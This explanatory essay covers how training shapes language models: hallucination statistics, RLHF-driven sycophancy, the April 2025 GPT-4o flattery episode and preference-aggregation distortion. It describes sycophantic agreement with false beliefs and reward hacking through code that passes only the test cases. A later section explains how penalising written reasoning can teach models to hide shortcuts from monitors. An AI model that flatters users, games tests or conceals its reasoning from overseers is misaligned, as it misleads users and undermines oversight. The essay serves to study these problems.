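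Fine-tuning on human responses corrected both errors. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models had typical ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on less data could make the ratios worse. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.2 before more data brought it back down. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a similar benefit from fine-tuning. A model told to answer as an American gave only one answer to 11 survey questions, while a model fine-tuned to represent Americans did so for none. For conservatives, fine-tuning reduced the number only from 10 to 6.

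The right amount of variety doesn't guarantee the right answers. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that says no 70% of the time and yes 30% of the time has the same rate of agreement. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if a model's distribution of answers approaches the human one, its variety does too, but the reverse does not hold. Their remedy also requires thousands of examples of what people say. A survey organisation has those, but nobody has a representative sample of the toasts that a particular sister would enjoy.

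### Facts without a pattern

A plausible answer can be false, and researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training would lead models to produce plausible but false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true. A base model imitates its training text, which is full of confident statements of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to get nearly all of it right. But no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has never read the date can only produce a plausible one.

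Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many are missing from it. If many people's birthdays appear just once, many others are probably missing. Under a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of new questions of the same kind will be about birthdays the model has never seen.

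Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the base model's error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, w is the number of wrong answers available for each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. To find δ, they take the statements to which the model gives a high probability, and compare how often these occur in the model's output and in the training text. Suppose s is 0.20, N is 100 million and δ is 0. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the limit is:

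0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.180

The base model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, which is close to that minimum.

The result assumes that the facts are arbitrary and unrelated to one another, that each has only one correct wording, that the training text contains no errors, and that the questions resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains falsehoods or a fact has several correct wordings. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier version of the result, which did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

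Of the theorem's assumptions, calibration is the easiest for developers to avoid. Pre-training pushes the calibration error δ toward zero, because a miscalibrated model could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has other goals, so it need not keep δ small. A model that always answered "I don't know" would be badly calibrated in this sense but would never state a falsehood. The theorem therefore explains why base models invent facts, but does not prove that a model must still do so after post-training.

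Some errors come from how a model processes text rather than from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because its tokens are chunks such as "EEP", not single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted them correctly by spelling out the word first. Reasoning cannot, however, supply a birthday that the model was never given.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under those rules, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

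Suppose two models can each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. The model that guesses scores 76 and the other scores 70, so a developer who chooses by test score will pick the one that guesses, even though it made 24 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (their paper prints 2). If a model is 60% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know". At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The honest model in the example would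 still score 70, while the one that guessed would drop to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk based on the same research, Vempala (2026) calls these "open rubric" evaluations. The threshold has to be open because the right amount of caution depends on the user. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may welcome a guess at 30% confidence, while a pharmacist checking a dose would not.

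The argument about tests is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether this changed how often they made things up. In another talk, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". Tests are also only one influence on a model, and developers can reward honesty in training however public benchmarks are scored.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in their framework. It counts a biography with one wrong date and a biography with twenty as equally wrong. It also does not cover answers that are wrong only because the user left something out, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. Search can supply many missing facts, but when it finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards guessing.

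### What happens when the prompt permits "I don't know"

A direct instruction can do a lot to stop models from guessing. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) gave three OpenAI models 50 questions with accompanying information. Only 10 were properly answerable. For the other 40, the information was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, and some prompts also demanded a confident answer. The table shows how often the models gave an unsupported or wrong answer.

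| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |

The two GPT-4o models could evidently detect most of the gaps, but did not act on them by default. With the instruction, each also declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen also tried a separate program that blocked answers when repeated attempts disagreed or had little support in the supplied text. It blocked no answers to the answerable questions, but it let through 70% of the GPT-4o models' answers on contradictory sources. A model can pass this check by consistently repeating one side of a contradiction.

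Four-fifths of the questions were designed to have no supported answer, so these percentages are not everyday error rates. The models are also far behind those of late 2026, so the results cannot show how often current systems invent facts. Any single rate would depend heavily on the questions. A system that almost always gets Einstein's birthday right could still get most birthdays wrong if they appear only in a local obituary.

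Variety and truth can also conflict. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The conflict is weaker when a question has many known answers. Verbalized sampling produced a wider range of answers to requests such as "Name a US state", and nearly all of them were correct. The conflict is stronger when a request calls for both invention and fact. The wedding toast needs a fresh joke and a true story about the sister, and if the prompt doesn't supply the story, the model would have to make one up to say anything original about her.

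## What do user ratings teach a model to do?

Training can pick up raters' preference for familiar responses, and also their preference for responses that agree with them. A model trained on these choices may learn sycophancy, which means affirming a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong. For example, if a user says they think Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model may praise their knowledge of geography, even though they would want to be corrected.

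### How a reward model learns from choices

People can more easily say which of two responses is better than give each a consistent mark out of ten. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model can then assign a reward to any response.

The reward model needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. A widely used one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

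chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Training applies the rule in reverse to infer rewards from people's choices. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the best fit puts A's reward 1 point above B's. Only the differences between rewards affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 to every reward would leave the predictions unchanged.

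If people also choose B over C 73% of the time, then A must be 2 points above C, and the model predicts that people would choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. This lets a developer get a consistent set of rewards from a limited number of comparisons. But it assumes that preferences add up this way, and people might actually choose A over C only 60% of the time.

A reward gap depends on both how much more people value one response than another and how reliably they pick the one they value more, which is called choice sharpness, λ. The gap alone therefore doesn't measure how much the difference matters to them. Careful raters who slightly prefer response A and hasty raters who strongly prefer it could both choose it 73% of the time, and the reward model would learn the same gap from either group.

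### What a choice leaves out

People usually choose between responses soon after reading them, before acting on either. Suppose a man who wants to open a café tells a chatbot he has found a bargain lease. One response congratulates him, and the other shows that the rent would take half his income. He might prefer the first response that evening and the second a year later, but the training data will contain only the choice he made that evening.

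The Bradley–Terry model could predict that choice perfectly and still produce a reward that works against his interests, because it describes only what people pick, not what happens to them afterwards. Paid raters don't solve this problem. They may be less attached to the café, but they won't find out how it did either, so they have to judge by how the two responses read.

### When training increases agreement

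In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. They then apply the reweighting formula, which multiplies each response's base probability by e^(β × reward).

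Training increases agreement with users exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for responses that agree than for those that don't, with each response weighted by how often the base model produces it.

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks how wide it must be. The base model's responses accept the mistake 30% of the time. Responses that accept it get a reward of 1, corrections get 0.5, and β is 2.

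| Response | Base probability | Reward | e^(β × reward) | Product | Trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.30 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| Corrects | 0.70 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 0.46 |

Before training, the model was more than twice as likely to correct the user as to agree. After training, it corrects the user less than half the time, so it is wrong more often than not. The reward gap that produced this change is only 0.5, which a reward model would learn if raters had a fairly mild preference for agreement, choosing the agreeing response 62% of the time.

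In this example, every response in a group has the same reward. When rewards vary within a group, comparing the two groups' average rewards can give the wrong answer. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0, and the tenth is so charming that it has a reward of 3. The agreeing responses then average 0.3, less than the 0.5 for corrections.

| β | Agreement after training, starting from 30% |
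|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.7% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 87% |

When corrections score better than agreement on average, weak optimisation pressure makes a model agree slightly less. Stronger pressure favours the highest-reward responses, even if they are rare, and these can be sycophantic. A developer who checked only the average scores could therefore end up with a more sycophantic model.

### Why a confident model changes less

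The size of the change in the agreement rate also depends on p, the base model's agreement rate. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The next table uses the same rewards and β as the Great Wall example but varies p.

| Agreement before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 73% |
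| 30% | 54% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% |

A model that almost always corrects a mistake before training on user ratings will therefore keep correcting it. Sycophancy should increase most on questions the base model answers inconsistently, such as those about obscure facts, where users are also less likely to spot the error. It should increase little when the base model is confidently wrong, because a model that already accepts a popular myth 99% of the time has little room to become more agreeable.

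A confident base model is safe from moderate optimisation pressure, but not from strong pressure. With β at 10 instead of 2, the model that started at 1% would agree 60% of the time.

### How raters' choices create the gap

Training can amplify a reward for agreement, which the reward model first learns from people's choices between responses. Shapira and colleagues trace this reward to what they call mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. When both responses agree, the choice can only show which kind of agreement people prefer.

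Raters' bias is measured as the average, over all mixed pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that people choose the agreeing response. If they choose it 62% of the time, the odds are 0.62 ÷ 0.38 and the logarithm is about 0.5. When the choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this bias equals the average reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the others. A positive bias therefore increases agreement, at least under weak optimisation pressure.

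Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still have a negative bias. Suppose the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the correction is especially clear and tactful. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Under weak pressure, training would make this model slightly less sycophantic, because the few excellent corrections outweigh the many mediocre ones.

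If real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the bias and the reward gap can differ. The analysis shows that if every choice rate, actual or predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, and the predictions for mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap can be at most 0.02 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22, smaller than the bias. With the bias of 0.5 in the Great Wall example, the reward gap would still be positive.

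Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement kinder, or less embarrassing for the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also hold the same mistaken belief and so think a correction is wrong.

Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person always shares the user's misconceptions. Separate raters would share only some of them.

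Neither kind of bias needs to favour one side of a debate. Raters might reward one response for agreeing with a climate sceptic and another for agreeing with an alarmist. Collecting prompts from both camps would not remove the bias, because the reward model can learn to score agreement itself highly.

### Testing the prediction

To see how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions from standard test sets. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses with instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it. Publicly available reward models then scored all 128.

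For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. The figure was slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer, and similar across test sets and reward models. Every prompt contained a mistake, so the figure does not estimate the share of everyday requests at risk. The responses were also written under instruction, and a model told to defend an error may write a more or less appealing response than one that defends it without being told to.

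A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Increasing N adds optimisation pressure without further training. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores just above every correction, the best of four responses will agree 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

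As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using a different model's responses, which makes the result more convincing than if they had used the same responses for both sorting and testing. Across the full set of prompts, a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version that had only been fine-tuned on examples.

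These experiments support the predicted direction of change but can't establish its size in commercial systems, whose developers may combine many reward signals and don't publish their reward models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described in detail what happened when such a change reached a product. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

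The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One of them was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

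A new signal can do this even if the old one remains. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.6 higher than agreement, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score agreement 1 higher than corrections. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.28 overall (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 1). With β at 2, training then lowers agreement from 30% to 20%. If the same two signals have equal weight, agreement leads by 0.2, and training raises it from 30% to 39%.

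Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most bias. The episode fits their conjecture but does not test it, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much the same kind of evidence had helped train the model, so a response that pleased users without serving them would have done well in both training and testing.

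The only warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

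Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

That should help people like the man with the café, who would eventually regret the flattering response. It would do less for someone who never discovers the mistake, because a person can stay satisfied for years with a false belief about history or a poem that nobody else enjoys.

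### Measurements from 2026

More recent evidence suggests models still give too much weight to what users tell them. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind study of AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 67.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands into a computer. It passed 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice from the user. A warning to look out for bad suggestions recovered part of the loss.

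Not all of this loss is sycophancy. People usually want an agent to use the method they suggest, and a model might follow bad advice because it can't tell that the advice is bad. But the improvement after a warning suggests that the model could have rejected some of the advice and by default did not. The user wanted the agent to follow their suggestion and also to complete the task, and these two wishes conflicted.

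The effect looks smaller in mathematics. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of fault into partly completed reasoning and had 13 models finish the problems. Sycophantic faults reduced small models' accuracy by about 10%, while mathematical errors reduced it by 50% to 60%. Larger models lost slightly less accuracy from the sycophantic faults.

Earlier studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sycophancy increasing in larger models. Both findings can be right because the earlier work tested whether a model endorses a user's view, while *Fragile Thoughts* measured whether it can still reach the right answer after a bad reasoning step. A large model might be better at correcting the reasoning and still avoid contradicting the user.

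None of these results shows how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations, or separates the effect of user ratings from other causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's strongest model.

### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement too much, a developer could subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief:

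penalty = (1 ÷ β) × log(average for agreeing responses ÷ average for corrections)

The averages are of e^(β × reward), and the penalty is zero if the formula gives a negative number. In the Great Wall example, the penalty is ½ × log(7.39 ÷ 2.72), or 0.5. Subtracting it from the reward for agreement makes the two rewards equal, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as the base model did.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a prompt, so training can still favour a clear response over a muddled one, both among responses that agree and among those that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing. The 30% that the base model learned from its training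 text remains, and removing it would take a larger penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions require the developer to know which beliefs are false. Without that knowledge, the penalty would also teach the model to contradict users who are right.

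The developer also needs a program that detects agreement, which users and models often express indirectly. A response that begins "Many people share your view" and then changes the subject might escape detection and leave the mistake uncorrected. Because training reinforces whatever earns reward, it would tend to favor responses that the detector misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown that their minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder one would.

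### Can comparisons ever remove sycophancy?

In the formal analysis, training on user preferences can either increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether raters are biased toward agreement or against it. If the two rewards in the Great Wall example are swapped, so that corrections have a reward of 1 and agreement has 0.5, training reduces agreement from 30% to 14%. With β at 10, agreement falls to about 0.3%. It never reaches zero, because the reweighting formula can't eliminate a response that the base model could produce, but few users would notice the difference.

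The experiments support the same conclusion. For most test prompts, the reward models already scored corrections higher, and stronger optimisation made the responses more truthful.

The case is much stronger for a narrower claim, that collecting more choices of the same kind would not help. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them without restriction, and the reward for agreement still appears whenever raters are biased toward it. If raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a million raters will teach the reward model the same mistake as a thousand, only more precisely. Raters have to choose differently, for instance because they have time to look up the facts.

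Developers can also use rewards that don't depend on what people like. For software or mathematics, a program can check whether the code passes its tests or the proof is valid. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favoured a user's false belief, the fault would lie in how the check was specified. For other requests, a model can judge responses against written rules. These methods avoid raters' preference for agreement, but training will still increase whatever the reward measures, whether or not the developer intended it.

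### When a penalty falls on written reasoning

Penalising a model's written reasoning could teach the model to hide shortcuts instead of avoiding them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how the model reached its result. During training, models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that only works on the test cases. If a developer penalised reasoning that mentions such a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it.

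The reweighting formula shows how both could happen at once. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 50% of the time, takes a shortcut and mentions it 40% of the time, and takes a shortcut silently 10% of the time. With β set to 1, training then subtracts 1 from the reward of any response that mentions a shortcut.

| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 50% | 67% |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 40% | 20% |
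| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10% | 13% |

Mentioned shortcuts fall by half, but shortcuts overall fall only from 50% to 33%, and silent ones become more common. A developer who counted only mentioned shortcuts would overestimate the improvement. The penalty shifts probability from mentioned shortcuts to silent shortcuts and honest attempts, in proportion to how likely each already was. If silent shortcuts also earned a higher reward than honest attempts because they passed more tests, their probability would rise even more.

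Sycophancy could become hidden in the same way. Penalizing a model for reasoning such as "the user will like this" might remove that sentence from its reasoning but leave the flattering answer, and most users see only the answer.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains why the authors' team at Google DeepMind wants to keep models' written reasoning readable. On easy tasks, this reasoning often does not reliably show how the model got its answer. On hard tasks, the model has to write out the steps to succeed, so the text should contain useful evidence about what it is doing. The team also developed a framework for judging when developers can train on this reasoning without making it much less readable.

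## What happens when one system serves people who want different things?

Raters can share a bias, such as a preference for answers that agree with them, but they can also want different things. A retired accountant and a twelve-year-old might each ask what inflation is, but no single explanation would be best for both.

A developer can pool everyone's choices and train one model on them. It can also group people by a declared or inferred trait, such as age, account type or language, and treat each group differently. Or it can adapt the system to each person. Products often combine these approaches. ChatGPT, for example, is trained on pooled ratings, applies extra safeguards to accounts that seem to belong to minors, and stores information about individual users.

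### Training for a user who doesn't exist

A standard reward model gives each response one reward, regardless of who is asking. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this as training for a "mythical" user, whose tastes best explain people's pooled choices but may not resemble those of any real user.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens when a reward model is trained on pooled comparisons from people who disagree. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the rewards rank responses in the same order as the Borda rule, a voting method that scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives.

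Suppose raters compare a funny wedding toast, a safe one and a dull one. They prefer the funny toast to the safe one 60% of the time, but to the dull one only 55% of the time, because some people find the funny toast's joke offensive. They prefer the safe toast to the dull one 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows what happens if the raters also see a near copy of the funny toast, which ties with the original.

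| Toast | Average win rate | After adding the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 53% |
| Funny | 57.5% | 55% |
| Dull | 32.5% | 37% |

With three toasts, the safe one gets the highest reward even though most people prefer the funny one to it. The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses, which critics say can put bland responses ahead of distinctive ones. Disagreement between raters can therefore lead to mode collapse, as can their taste for the familiar.

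Adding the copy puts the funny toast first, although nobody's taste has changed. Language models often write several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but the developer has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as neighbours.

A real reward model must also score every response with the same limited set of parameters. In some constructed cases, this leads it to rank a response above one that every rater prefers.

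### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Pooled choices also don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose that 60% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Most users would choose A, but B has the higher average value, 0.66 against 0.40, because the minority's preference is much stronger.

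Whether training leads to this depends on λ, which measures how consistently people choose the response they value more. The probability that a person chooses that response follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with λ times the difference in value between the two responses as the exponent.

| | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's chance of choosing B | 38% | 1% |
| Minority's chance of choosing B | 98% | almost 100% |
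| B's share of all choices | 62% | 40% |

At λ = 5, B wins and gets the higher reward. At λ = 50, A wins about 60% of the comparisons, and a strongly optimised model would return A nearly every time. The winner changes from B to A at a λ of about 16.

Noisier choices are more useful here because the noise depends on how much a person cares. Someone with a slight preference often picks the response they like less, while someone with a strong preference rarely does, so the win rate partly reflects how strongly people feel. When everyone reliably picks their favourite, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. But as λ approaches zero and choices get noisier, every win rate approaches 50%, and a developer needs more and more comparisons to tell the responses apart.

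### A loss that more data cannot remove

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage from pooling with a ratio called distortion. It is the best average value a training method could have given users, divided by the average value it gave them, for the population on which the method does worst. A method that always returned A to the population above would have a ratio of 0.66 ÷ 0.40, or 1.65, for that population. Its distortion could be much higher, because it might do worse on other populations.

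They prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(λ ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−λ)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λ))

This comes to about 1.08 for λ = 1, 2.5 for λ = 5 and 25 for λ = 50.

The proof uses a population whose combined choices show no preference for any option. Suppose there are hundreds of possible toasts and λ is 5. A minority of 20% value one special toast at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special toast at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special toast wins about 99% of its comparisons among the minority and 38% among the majority, or half overall (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.50). Comparisons between the other toasts also split evenly.

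Each comparison is therefore equally likely to go either way, whichever toast is the special one, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't help a developer identify it. The special toast's value averages 0.20 and the others' averages 0.08, so a developer who can't identify it gives users about 40% of the value they could have had.

Asking each person for a second comparison could help. Someone who chose the special toast over one alternative would almost certainly choose it over another, and that consistency would reveal their preference. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to work out which types of people make up a population. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. The standard training method uses neither the pattern across a person's choices nor the time they take to choose.

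### Nash learning

An alternative method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two output distributions instead of giving responses a reward. Each produces a response, and the one whose response people prefer wins. The method looks for a distribution that no other can beat more than half the time.

In the example with three toasts, Nash learning would always return the funny toast because that toast beats both others, and adding an exact copy would make no difference. Sometimes no response beats all the others. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Nash learning would then return each a third of the time.

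Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion. The next table compares it with standard training that sets no limit on how far the model can move from the base model.

| λ | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |

The limits of 5.1 and 50 follow from a result in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026). The original analysis could show only that the distortion at λ = 50 was at most 625.

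Nash learning's advantage is in the worst case, and it doesn't help every population. Nash learning would also return A every time for the 60% and 40% groups described earlier, with λ at 50, because A wins most comparisons.

The difference between the methods can be much larger when the trained model has to stay close to the base model, as it usually does. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which nearly all the comparisons involve a response C that the base model almost never produces. The base model mostly produces A and B, but their rewards depend on how often each beats C.

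Suppose λ is 10. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B each lose to C more than 99.9% of the time, but B loses slightly less often because of those two people, so it gets a higher reward than A. Training can't make C common enough to matter, so it moves the model toward B, whose average value is 0.0002, about 1/500 of A's. In such cases, the loss grows exponentially with λ, while under Nash learning it stays within the limit in the table.

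### Is standard training as bad as that?

The example requires a very odd dataset. For B to get the higher reward, its comparisons with C would have to outnumber its comparisons with A by more than 20,000 to one.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, argues that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, who also worked on the original analysis, changed two of its assumptions. They studied a version of standard training that clips rewards, cutting off extreme values before optimisation, and they accounted for how closely the responses people compare match those the base model produces.

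If the responses in the comparisons have the same distribution as the base model's output, the distortion of standard training is proportional to λ, as it is for Nash learning, though possibly with a larger constant. If the distributions differ, the distortion in a representative case is roughly proportional to λ × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the mismatch. B would be about 7 if a response appeared 1,000 times as often in the comparisons as in the base model's output, and about 14 if it appeared a million times as often. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore concludes that the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

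This addresses the most alarming result but does not remove the unavoidable loss. The two papers are compatible, and which of them better describes a product depends on how its developer collected the data. The mismatch should be small if the developer asks people to compare fresh responses from the model it is about to train, but could be much larger if it reuses comparisons of another model's responses.

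Both papers describe worst cases in an idealised setting, and neither estimates how much value users of an actual chatbot lose. That loss would be hard to estimate because a developer would need to know how much people value each response, and λ for real raters is also uncertain.

The same problem affects public rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena shows people responses from two anonymous models, asks which they prefer and fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to the results. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model may not be the one that gives users the most value on average. Someone who chooses a chatbot by its rank may be relying on combined preferences that no real user holds.

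### Protecting each group

A system can serve its users well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) presents a method that gives each group in a chosen list a separate guarantee. The method relies on the fact that a system with user accounts has some information about its users and can treat them differently.

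Training a separate model for each group is impractical because people belong to more than one. The same person may be over 60, a parent and a coffee expert. Ten such traits can combine in 1,024 ways, and most combinations would include too few people to learn from.

The method, GLHF, instead keeps one distribution over responses for each group. A person who belongs to several groups receives a weighted mixture of their distributions. In each round of training, one person compares two responses, and GLHF updates the distribution of every group that person belongs to. It also gives more weight to groups whose distributions perform better than the mixture. The finished system averages the mixtures from all the rounds.

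With enough comparisons, every group's distortion stays within the limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. At λ = 5, each group would get at least about 40% of the value it would get from the single distribution that is best for it. If a group's members all share a favourite response and training allows the model to return it, the group's distortion approaches 1, the value at which nothing is lost.

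Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure how much value each of six overlapping groups received. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The figures below are for the group that did worst in each run. A score of 1 means the group did as well as it would have with its own best distribution.

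| Method | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
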